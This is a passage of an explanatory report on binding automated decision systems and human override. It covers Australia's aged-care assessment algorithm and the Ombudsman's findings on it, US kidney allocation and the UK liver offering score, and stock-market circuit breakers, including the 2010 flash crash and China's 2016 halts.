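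Other evidence of harm is hard to separate from the shortage of care. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a carer writes that their partner, who has a brain tumour, went from level 3 of four under the old system to level 3 of eight under the new one, with only "a fraction of the support", and would have to give up physiotherapy. The petition also cites the television program *Four Corners*, which found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already found they needed. That year ended four months before the algorithm became binding, so those deaths are evidence of long waits rather than a fault in the algorithm.

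In July 2026 the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the IAT among several features of the program that were "all too often accelerating decline". The others included long waits, rising prices and the structure of co-payments. This conclusion is significant because it comes from an official watchdog, but the list does not isolate the algorithm's effect.

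Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt, according to Aged Care Guide. In aged care, unlike in Robodebt, the law prescribes the result and an assessor talks to each person. The two are more alike after a mistake, because the person affected must notice the error and challenge it without a full account of the calculation. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* adds that Australia's disability insurance scheme is also moving towards software that generates budgets after an assessment of needs.

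### Corrections and reviews

The department can correct some mistakes without a formal appeal. Delegates can ask for a correction within 42 days of the original decision. The June 2026 edition of the manual describes a new function that lets a delegate return a completed assessment to the assessor for amendment. This can prevent an error from taking effect, but the delegate still cannot choose the level. HelloCare called the government's June changes to error correction inadequate for much the same reason.

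A person who disagrees with the decision has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider it. Aged Care Guide reported that the number of requests had grown nearly sixfold by mid-2026. Among the requests it listed as closed, reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and the department had found that 102 had no legal standing.

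Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or changed, but 24 per cent of all 541 requests in the four groups. Neither percentage measures how often the algorithm was wrong, because people are more likely to ask for a review if their level looks clearly too low, and hardly anyone will complain of getting too much. A confused or very ill person may not manage to ask within 28 days, even if the decision is wrong. The 215 withdrawals are also ambiguous, since some people may have given up while others may have got what they wanted through a correction or a new assessment.

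The results also depend on what reviewers are allowed to change. If they must follow the same rules as the delegate, a successful review will usually mean that somebody recorded an answer wrongly or misapplied the rules. A decision that reviewers upheld could still be clinically wrong, because the formula may have produced a poor result from accurate answers. The success rate could therefore overstate or understate the algorithm's faults. The sharp rise in requests is clearer evidence that many more people were dissatisfied, although some increase was likely under any new program.

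### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026, after hundreds of complaints. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the investigation would cover the complaints but not the algorithm itself. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that this could miss the central issue. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation and stressed the need for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

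The Ombudsman published the report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, its main finding was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the law gave them no authority to do so. The department had also not adequately explained to the public how assessment answers produced a result.

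The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on the transparency, review and auditing of automated decisions. The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the equations were simple enough for an expert to check, but outside experts could not do so while the department withheld them.

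The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before the report and 11 months after the program began. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results. Reproducibility is a good test of whether the department has published enough, because an expert who can reproduce a result can also find which answer or equation caused it. The ACLU's experts did this with Idaho's formula after a judge ordered its disclosure.

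The critics' complaint in April was partly right. The investigation went well beyond individual complaints, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The report therefore supports the conclusion that the system lacked safeguards, though not that the algorithm makes more mistakes than assessors would.

The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

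### Attempts to restore the override

Members of parliament had already tried to change the law. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight, and Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill to let assessors override the algorithm again. The bill passed the Senate before the winter break with the support of everyone except the governing Labor Party, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, published by The Nationals, an opposition party. It also had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the petition accused the government of blocking it there. The bill had evidently not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no power to replace a result.

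A Senate committee looking into Support at Home then made a similar recommendation, that clinicians should be able to override the assessment algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 26 November 2026). *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes the committee's interim report as calling for immediate legislation. The committee found that flawed scoring caused severe delays and forced people into hospital or residential care too early. An override would not repair the faults that produced the wrong scores, as Yesil Science points out, and Michigan's experience suggests that human involvement does little if staff have to apply the same faulty rules. But an override would at least let an assessor protect one person while the department worked on the formula for everyone.

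The government chose a more limited remedy. It announced that it would legislate to allow a result to be referred to the System Governor, the Act's name for the department head, who could change it in "extenuating circumstances". Rae called this a "practical, responsible safety net". The provider body Ageing Australia welcomed the plan, which it said would cover both funding levels and priorities where the result was "clearly incorrect".

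The government's plan would still not let assessors decide ordinary cases. That should make changes rarer and more consistent than under the Ombudsman's proposal, which would let the delegate act as soon as a result looked clinically inappropriate. But a result can be wrong by a level or two even in an unexceptional case, and a frail person may not be able to wait for a second official to consider it. The value of the new route will depend on how strictly the department defines an exceptional case and how quickly it decides.

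The government expects the route to open in January 2027, 14 months after the algorithm became binding. It has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and plans to publish the findings and table them in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

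## Organ allocation: a ranking that hospitals must follow

When someone in the United States dies and leaves kidneys fit for transplant, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them, in what transplant staff call a *match run*. The organ procurement organisation, the regional body that recovers organs from deceased donors, must offer each kidney to hospitals in the order of the list. Like the Australian officials who sign aged-care decisions, its staff carry out the result but may not change it. Princeton Alumni Weekly put the number of people on US waiting lists at a hundred thousand. Each kidney can go to only one person, and a rule that moves one patient up the list moves others down.

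### How the match run orders candidates

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose members include transplant hospitals and procurement organisations, writes and publishes the rules, so anyone can work out a patient's points, which Australians could not do with the aged-care formula when it took effect. This section uses OPTN's *Policies* (2024). The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, keeps a log of changes. That log, HRSA's *Policies*, lists no later change to the kidney points up to November 2025.

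The software first removes candidates whose blood type or body size is incompatible with the organ. It then sorts the rest into numbered classes with a fixed order. For a kidney of middling quality, people whose immune systems react to almost every donor come first, followed by people who once donated an organ and then by medically urgent patients. Nearby candidates with no special priority are in class 28 of 32.

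Points determine the order of candidates within a class. A candidate earns one point for each year of waiting, counted by the day. An adult's waiting time starts when they begin regular dialysis or when they are on the list with kidney function of 20 millilitres a minute or less, whichever comes first. *Sensitised* patients, whose immune systems would attack many donors' tissue, get extra points that rise steeply with the share of donors they react to. A patient who reacts to 55 per cent of donors gets 0.48 points, while one who reacts to 100 per cent gets 202.10, as many as about 202 years of waiting would earn. A good match on a group of tissue markers called HLA-DR adds up to two points. Candidates at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor also get up to two points, calculated as 2 − (2/250) × distance.

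Suppose three adults are in class 28 for the same kidney.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 6 years: 6.00 | 3 years: 3.00 | 5 years: 5.00 |
| Share of donors she or he reacts to | 0%: 0.00 | 87%: 4.05 | 55%: 0.48 |
| HLA-DR mismatches | One: 1.00 | One: 1.00 | None: 2.00 |
| Distance in nautical miles | 200: 0.40 | 125: 1.00 | 50: 1.60 |
| **Total points** | **7.40** | **9.05** | **9.08** |

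Cara gets the first offer, then Ben, then Ana. Ana has waited twice as long as Ben, but he can accept a kidney from only about one donor in eight and may not be offered another suitable one for years. Cara's lead over Ben equals the points for 11 days of waiting, or for less than four nautical miles of distance. Points rank patients only within a class. If doctors certified Ana as medically urgent because the usual ways of connecting her to dialysis had failed, she would move to class 6 and come first with the same 7.40 points.

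### What surgeons can still decide

The match run determines who is offered the organ, but the patient's surgeon or physician ultimately decides whether to transplant it. A hospital can also set limits in advance, for example on donors with certain infections, so that its patients do not receive offers they would refuse.

A surgeon can override the ranking by refusing a kidney for Cara, but cannot give that kidney to another patient in the same hospital. A hospital that has already accepted the kidney must release it and explain why. The kidney then goes to other candidates under the same rules.

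Members of the network can take a dispute over allocation to a committee and then to the board, but by then the kidney has been transplanted into someone else. An appeal is therefore of little use to the patient who missed out, and most of what patients can usefully contest is in the allocation rules.

### Ten years of argument over the formula

The network's authority comes from the National Organ Transplant Act and a federal regulation known as the Final Rule. Section 1138 of the Social Security Act also requires transplant hospitals to follow the network's rules, according to PolicyRisk's *HRSA Tweaks Transplant Network Membership Paperwork Again*. Congress left the number of points for each factor to the network, which publishes proposals for comment before its board votes.

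Until December 2014, a patient's rank for a kidney depended largely on waiting time. Patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials worked out a replacement from 2004 to 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Voices in the Code*, a summary of the scholar David G. Robinson's book on the process. One early model gave great weight to the years of life a transplant would add. This would get the most out of scarce organs, but it favours younger patients, which raised a problem under age discrimination law. Stanford HAI connects the episode to one of Robinson's main lessons, that public input can shape an algorithm only within limits set by legal and political authorities.

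In the proposal that went out for comment in 2012, OPTN tried to balance longer survival after a transplant with using more of the donated kidneys and giving hard-to-match patients a better chance. Analysts simulated how draft rules would redistribute kidneys among groups of patients. OPTN announced the board's decision in July 2013, with the changes to take effect in two phases (OPTN, 2013).

Under the current rules, adults get priority for expected survival only if they are in the top fifth of candidates on that measure, and only for the best fifth of kidneys. The software estimates expected survival from age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. Age therefore still affects priority, but much less than it would have under the longevity model.

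The public debate over kidney allocation let opponents argue about a specific rule before anyone missed out on a kidney because of it. Michigan held no comparable public process before giving its fraud software authority. The debate did not ensure that the forecasts were accurate, however. Four years after the new system began, it had not achieved its aim of getting more high-risk kidneys into patients. The OPTN also had to revise the geographic rules, and in March 2021 it replaced the old local and regional boundaries with a 250-nautical-mile circle and points for proximity.

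### A biased input and the restored waiting time

Robinson also warns that an algorithm's design draws attention to some issues and obscures others. This may help explain why a serious error remained, throughout the long debate over points, in one of the numbers that hospitals entered into the system.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Some formulas included an adjustment for Black patients that made their kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, according to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses US transplant data. If the adjustment raised a woman's estimate from 18 to 21, she would not start to earn waiting time, as she would have at 18. The match run would later apply its rules correctly, but using a starting date that was too late.

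The board voted to ban race-based formulas on 27 June 2022, and the ban took effect a month later. It protected future patients but did not restore the waiting time existing candidates had lost. A second rule, meant to restore that time, began on 5 January 2023. The first draft, OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, made participation optional for hospitals. The final version required every kidney programme to look for affected Black candidates and apply for the correction on their behalf, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Under OPTN's board paper, hospitals had 365 days to review their lists.

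Requiring hospitals to do this was probably the most important choice in the repair. Few patients could have known that a formula had delayed their starting date, so individual appeals would have missed many of them, as they did in Robodebt and Michigan. The correction still depended on old records, because a hospital had to document that the patient's kidney function was above 20 with the adjustment and at or below 20 without it. OPTN's *Waiting Time Modifications for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* notes that some patients might be able to supply the evidence themselves.

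From January 2023 to June 2025, 21,119 candidates regained waiting time. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues counted 51,061 years in total, with a median of 1.7 years per person, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*. The average works out at 2.4 years, so some people must have gained far more than the median. One woman told Good Morning America that her start date had moved from 2019 to 2015. If Ana were entitled to even the median correction, her total would rise from 7.40 points to 9.10, moving her from third place to first.

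The study linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reported that transplant rates had since begun to fall, and experts blamed barriers that keep people off the waiting list. Some levelling-off was likely anyway, because restoring lost time is a one-off correction whose effect fades as the people who benefit get transplants. The policy also could not recover kidneys already given to others or help people who had died waiting.

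The network's score for the quality of a donor's kidney included the donor's race as a factor until 31 October 2024, more than two years after the ban on race-based estimates of patients' kidney function.

### Kidneys that skip the list

While the network was correcting the order, procurement organisations were increasingly departing from it. In 2020, 342 kidneys went to patients out of sequence, or 2 per cent of transplants from deceased donors. By 2023 the number was 2,927, or 16 per cent. These figures come from a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which the law firm Hooper Lundy summarised in *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) discusses a different study, in which the count for 2024 was 4,595.

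The main argument for skipping the list is speed, because a kidney deteriorates outside the body. Once a procurement organisation has supplied the required information, the first hospital has an hour to answer. Each later hospital that has expressed interest gets 30 minutes when its turn comes, so ten refusals could take five and a half hours. Calling a hospital known to accept difficult kidneys may save an organ that would otherwise go to waste.

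Hospitals contribute to the delay. According to the American Society of Nephrology, even small changes in a hospital's success rate can affect its standing with the network, which encourages some hospitals to turn down riskier kidneys. Procurement organisations have the opposite incentive, to place as many kidneys as possible. A hospital's caution can hurt patients who would live longer with an imperfect kidney than on dialysis.

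The evidence suggests that organisations now skip the list for much more than last-minute rescues. According to Yu, the median place on the list at which they abandoned the order fell from 393 to 28. It is reasonable to conclude that a kidney is hard to place after 392 unsuccessful offers, but this is much less clear after 27. The share of kidneys that nobody used also rose between 2020 and 2023, which weakens the case for such a large increase in skipping. Skipping the list may still have saved organs, because procurement organisations may have been recovering more kidneys of poor quality.

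Patients whom the procurement organisation passes over lose the chance of an organ "to which they were matched", as OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* puts it. A patient at a hospital that responds quickly may gain, and so may someone who gets a kidney that would otherwise have gone unused. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* study found significant socioeconomic disparities in who received these kidneys. This is a predictable danger of an informal override, because the organisation can choose which hospital to call and the published points no longer constrain its choice.

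On 21 February 2025, the Secretary of Health and Human Services directed the network to address allocation out of sequence. The network's reply (OPTN, 2025) shows that the government wanted clearer allocation rules and a plan to make members follow them, but it also wanted compliance with the federal provision on wasted organs. On 30 May, HRSA (2025) described allocation out of sequence as a breach of both the Final Rule and the network's policies.

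A rule from 2024 already let the network make exceptions by approving faster procedures for particular kinds of organ, provided that it published each procedure and monitored its effects on children, women and non-white patients. But The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) reported that no such procedure was in force in August 2025 and told members to follow the match run. In September, minutes from OPTN (2025) recorded a recommendation to extend the rule to the end of 2026 so that the network could test new procedures.

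By January 2026 the network had ideas but no finished policy. One idea was to let several hospitals assess a hard-to-place kidney at the same time, with the kidney still going to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted it (OPTN, 2026). This looks like the most promising approach, because it would reduce the delay without letting anyone choose the recipient. An early trial of a faster kidney pathway gives some support to the view that kidneys can be placed faster while still following the ranking. The Alliance's *Advancements in Action* reported a 7 per cent reduction in the rate of unused kidneys without bypassing the allocation rules.

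In April the board heard that allocation out of sequence had declined since 2025, though the summary from OPTN (2026) gave no figure. According to the summary, the network had consistently tracked offers only for organs that were later transplanted. A new definition would require an electronic record of every offer. Some other reforms were on hold because they needed changes to the computer system.

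### The UK's liver score

Waiting time is the main source of points for most US kidney candidates. The United Kingdom instead ranks most adults who need a liver by how much a particular organ would help them. NHS Blood and Transplant's National Liver Offering Scheme replaced regional offering with a national list in 2018. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the scheme's Transplant Benefit Score, which combines a model of survival on the waiting list with a model of survival after a transplant. The patient with the biggest difference between the two predictions gets priority.

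Critics objected that the score put younger patients at a disadvantage, largely because it counts only survival over the next five years. For example, a 25-year-old might live for 3 of those years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, a gain of 1.8 years. A 60-year-old might live for 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one, a gain of 2.8. The older patient would rank higher, although the younger one might have gained decades after the fifth year.

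The scheme did move livers from younger to older patients. Its defenders can reply that it also equalised death rates across age groups. They can also cite Allen and colleagues, who found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after transplant did not suffer. These results are good evidence that the scheme met its aims, but they do not settle the objection. Equal death rates are fair if each death counts the same, but if years of life matter more, a young person's death is a greater loss, and a five-year horizon leaves out most of that loss.

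NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the statistics behind the score but still ranks patients by benefit. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports that staff got "unexpected results" when they tried to update the models, and traced them partly to which years' patients they used as a baseline. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022.

The scheme also had a workable fallback. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* describes how, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the service let hospitals consider any of their patients for a liver from late March to early July 2020, rather than only the one the scheme had named. Unlike Arkansas when a judge barred its care formula, the liver service could keep treating people without its ranking because surgeons could still choose a recipient.

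A broader review has since considered whether the scheme should continue in its current form. The British Liver Trust collected patients' views for the review and noted that the scheme had received both positive responses and concerns. In September 2025, seven years after the score came into use, patient groups were still asking for independent experts to review the algorithm. They wrote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) that the weight given to each factor was unclear, and warned that this could damage patients' trust in their doctors.

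## Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move by a set amount. Like the rules of the kidney match run, it is published and applies to everyone, but the halt starts within seconds and usually ends within minutes. Nobody has to approve a halt, and no trader can get an exemption.

US exchanges have a market-wide circuit breaker, which stops all trading in shares and share options after a severe fall. They also have a limit-up limit-down rule, which restricts the price of a single stock and can pause trading in that stock.

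### The market-wide circuit breaker

The market-wide rule depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out the thresholds in the order that made the rule permanent, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The table applies them to a previous close of 5,000.

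| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the two lower thresholds can halt trading only once a day. The 3:25 p.m. cut-off is meant to allow an orderly close at 4 p.m. A halt lasts at least fifteen minutes, and can last longer because each exchange then has to reopen its stocks. In March 2020, some took up to half an hour longer.

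The rule makes trading halts across the whole market depend on one index, which a private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates. Three data centres in different places compute the index separately, but in 2022 it still had no fully independent backup. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) acknowledged this as a single point of failure, and S&P Dow Jones Indices said it planned to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well.

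### Limit-up limit-down: a $100 stock

The single-stock rule sets a band around a *reference price*, the average price of trades in the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan, the website of the committee that runs the scheme, the band is 5 per cent either way for most large companies' shares and 10 per cent for most others. The band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

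Suppose a large company's stock has a reference price of $100. The limits are 5% below and above that price, at $95 and $105. No exchange may execute a trade outside them.

Now bad news arrives, and sellers cut their prices until the lowest offer is $95. The stock immediately enters a *limit state*. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it on every exchange for five minutes.

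The listing exchange then reopens the stock with an auction, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. An auction gathers buy and sell orders and executes as many as possible at a single price. The orders in this example might add up as follows.

| Possible price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | 3,000 | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| $93 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
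| $91 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The stock reopens at $93, which becomes the new reference price, so the limits move to $88.35 and $97.65. A stock can therefore still lose most of its value in a day, but the rule makes the price fall in stages, with time between them for buyers to appear.

A slow fall in a stock's price may not trigger a pause. If the price drops by 1 per cent a minute, it stays only about 3 per cent below its five-minute average, and the band moves down with it. After 20 minutes the stock has lost nearly a fifth of its value without reaching the limit. This design seems right for catching sudden gaps in trading, but it offers little protection against steady panic selling.

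### From the 1987 crash to permanent rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 23 per cent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers across the markets for shares, options and futures. The exchanges then wrote the rules themselves, and the SEC approved them in October 1988. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, an exchange must submit such a rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and checks that it is consistent with the Act.

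The 1988 rule stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12 per cent, and for two hours if it fell 400 points, or 19 per cent. Share prices rose so much that by July 1996 these thresholds were only 4.5 and 7 per cent. The SEC allowed the exchanges to shorten the halts in 1996 and raise the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in 1997. On 27 October 1997 the market reached the first threshold after falling about 4.5 per cent, reopened half an hour later and soon reached the second. The industry thought that neither fall had justified a halt.

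In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages of 10, 20 and 30, and in 2012 they adopted the present ones. The original rule had become far stricter without anyone deciding that it should, because its thresholds stayed the same as the market rose. Idaho's home-care formula had a similar problem, since officials knew it needed recalibrating every year but did not do it. The exchanges and the SEC, however, eventually revised their thresholds, and the S&P 500 levels now update every day.

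The exchanges filed the limit-up limit-down plan in April 2011, according to the Federal Register (2017). The SEC approved it as a pilot on 31 May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019. On the same day in 2012, the SEC also approved the current market-wide thresholds as a pilot, and took almost ten years to make them permanent. The halts were binding throughout the pilots, but the authority for them would expire unless the SEC renewed it, so the exchanges had to keep returning with evidence.

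The rule on market-wide halts became permanent with conditions. The exchanges must take part in industry-wide tests, and large trading firms must test at least once a year that their systems can receive the messages that stop and restart trading. After any market-wide halt, the exchanges have six months to analyse it and report to the SEC. They must also review the rule after any market fall of more than 5 per cent, even if trading never stopped. None of the government systems in Australia, Michigan, Arkansas or Idaho started with a comparable requirement for performance reviews.

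### What people can still decide

When a market-wide halt looks likely, exchange and regulatory staff join a conference call. In March 2020, they opened the call before each halt, used it to coordinate the halt rather than approve it, and stayed on until every stock had reopened.

Staff have more freedom over single stocks. The listing exchange can extend a five-minute pause. It can also pause trading in a stock that enters a *straddle state* and is trading abnormally. In the $100 example, a straddle state would occur if the highest bid were $94 and the lowest offer $97. Nobody could sell at $94, because that is below the $95 lower limit, but the stock would not enter a limit state because the lowest offer would still be above $95. The SEC itself can also suspend trading in an emergency.

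Traders can cancel orders or submit new ones during a halt, and nobody has to trade when it ends. Appealing a halt would be useless because it would end before anyone could hear the appeal. The lack of a useful appeal matters much less here than it did for the people whose care Arkansas had cut, because a halt can be costly to someone who urgently needs to sell but doesn't take away their shares.

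### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share prices dropped by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Prices were already down that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

*Flash Crash report released* (2010) summarises a joint staff report on the crash by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. The fund company's algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined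 holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few other buyers had arrived. It sold the 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

At 2:45:28 p.m. on May 6, 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Many traders leave *stop orders*, instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and one batch of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the software stops matching orders if it calculates that stop orders would move the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-Mini. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause.

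When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose. According to the joint staff report, the pause gave buyers time to return. The timing supports this explanation, though a single episode cannot prove it. The price reached its low just as the pause began, and the fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., so the recovery did not depend on the large seller stopping.

The stock market had no equivalent. The Dow fell about 9 per cent at its lowest point, short of the 10 per cent then needed to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. The NYSE had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a stock, but it did not bind other exchanges. It slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10 p.m., and less than two minutes later someone sold Accenture shares elsewhere for one cent each. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Mary Schapiro,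 who then chaired the SEC, told Congress that some people thought the mechanism had sent orders to other exchanges when buyers were scarce, while others thought it had attracted buyers (Schapiro, 2010).

Trading firms' own software also stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong or some disaster had occurred. This was prudent for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that almost no buyers remained. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with *stub quotes*, bids of as little as a cent that firms had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Schapiro observed that automated systems "follow their coded logic regardless of outcome", and thought a person would probably have prevented those sales.

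In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual stocks. If a stock moved 10 per cent in five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. This coordinated the exchanges, but the halt came only after somebody had traded at a bad price. The limit-up limit-down rule, which replaced the circuit breakers, prevents such trades.

### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

The new rule ran into problems on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. The SEC later counted 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many stocks and themselves trade like a stock. Trading in each affected product therefore halted more than three times on average, while about 80 per cent of such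 products had no halts.

A fund's shares should be worth roughly as much as the stocks it owns. But nearly half of the stocks these funds held did not start trading on time at the NYSE, which had its own safeguards against a disorderly opening. Traders therefore could not tell what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices collapsed. A five-minute halt was sometimes too short to resolve this. Some funds and rarely traded stocks were "quickly re-halted", a critic said in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. Halts can thus make one another worse, because when one stock is paused, traders lose a price they need to value something else.

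The exchanges changed how they set the day's first reference price. According to an NYSE fact sheet, if a stock opened without a trade, the reference used to be the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. Suppose a stock closed at $98 and opened the next day with one bid at $60 and one offer at $100. The midpoint would be $80 and the 5 per cent band $76 to $84, so nobody could trade at a sensible price of $95. The LULD Plan now uses the previous day's closing price in that situation. A 2017 amendment dealt with how stocks reopen after a pause. S&P Dow Jones Indices also began calculating the S&P 500 from prices on all exchanges, which made the index more reliable when some stocks had not opened on their home exchange.

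### The four halts of March 2020

The market first reached the 7 per cent threshold on 9 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. It did so again on 12, 16 and 18 March, and on 16 March trading halted one second after the opening bell.

The mechanism worked almost exactly as the exchanges had planned. Each time, trading stopped in more than 9,000 stocks and funds, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The small exceptions were about 5,000 trades that went through on options exchanges after the halts began. The exchanges involved cancelled those trades and then reduced the delay in their systems.

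It is less certain that the halts calmed investors. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers studied the episodes and reported that price swings had eased or stabilised afterwards. The NYSE concluded that the halts had worked as intended, but the SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came so soon after opening that there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also normally become steadier as the morning goes on, and some stocks became more volatile after the halts. The SEC found no apparent harm from the halts and made the rule permanent on that basis. This was a reasonable standard for something so rare, since the index had fallen by 7 per cent during a trading day only 16 times since 1962. The main case for the halts is still that a short break seems sensible and does little damage, rather than any measured benefit.

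On 4 April 2025 the S&P 500 fell by about 6 per cent after President Trump announced new tariffs. The fall was too small to halt trading, but it required a review under the 2022 order.

### The magnet effect

Some economists think a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt, which is known as the *magnet effect*. Suppose an investor plans to sell shares this week. The market is down 6 per cent, and trading will halt if it falls 7 per cent. If she waits, she may be unable to sell, so she sells now. If enough investors do the same, the market reaches 7 per cent partly because the halt exists. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor, modelled the effect in 1994 and showed that traders who can choose when to trade may bring their orders forward as the price nears the limit, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

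The effect is hard to detect because a price close to its limit has usually been falling for some reason, which may keep pushing it down. Researchers have to work out how the price would have moved without the limit.

In 2003, David Cho and colleagues tested for a magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they near a limit. They used five-minute price changes on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where no stock could move more than 7 per cent in a day, and allowed for ordinary momentum. Prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one, so greedy or impatient buying may matter as much as panic. David Abad and Roberto Pascual studied the Spanish exchange in 2007 and found no magnet effect. Prices tended to slow down or turn back as they approached the limit.

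The two results may both be right, because the limits had different consequences. A Taiwanese stock could stay at its limit for the rest of the day. On the Spanish exchange, reaching the limit triggered a short auction, so an investor who waited could still sell within minutes and had less reason to hurry. The US pause for single stocks is closer to the Spanish arrangement.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell to both thresholds. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that night, after four trading days, and acknowledged a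 magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards the threshold.

China's circuit breaker gave investors a reason to sell quickly after the first halt, because a further fall of only 2 percentage points would lock them in until the next day. On 7 January, the index fell that far within a couple of minutes of reopening. In the United States, the market must fall another 6 points after the first halt to trigger a second, which lasts only 15 minutes. The Chinese circuit breaker failed to steady the market, but it is unclear how much of the selling it caused, because the evidence comes from two bad days in a market that was already falling, and there are no comparable days without the rule.

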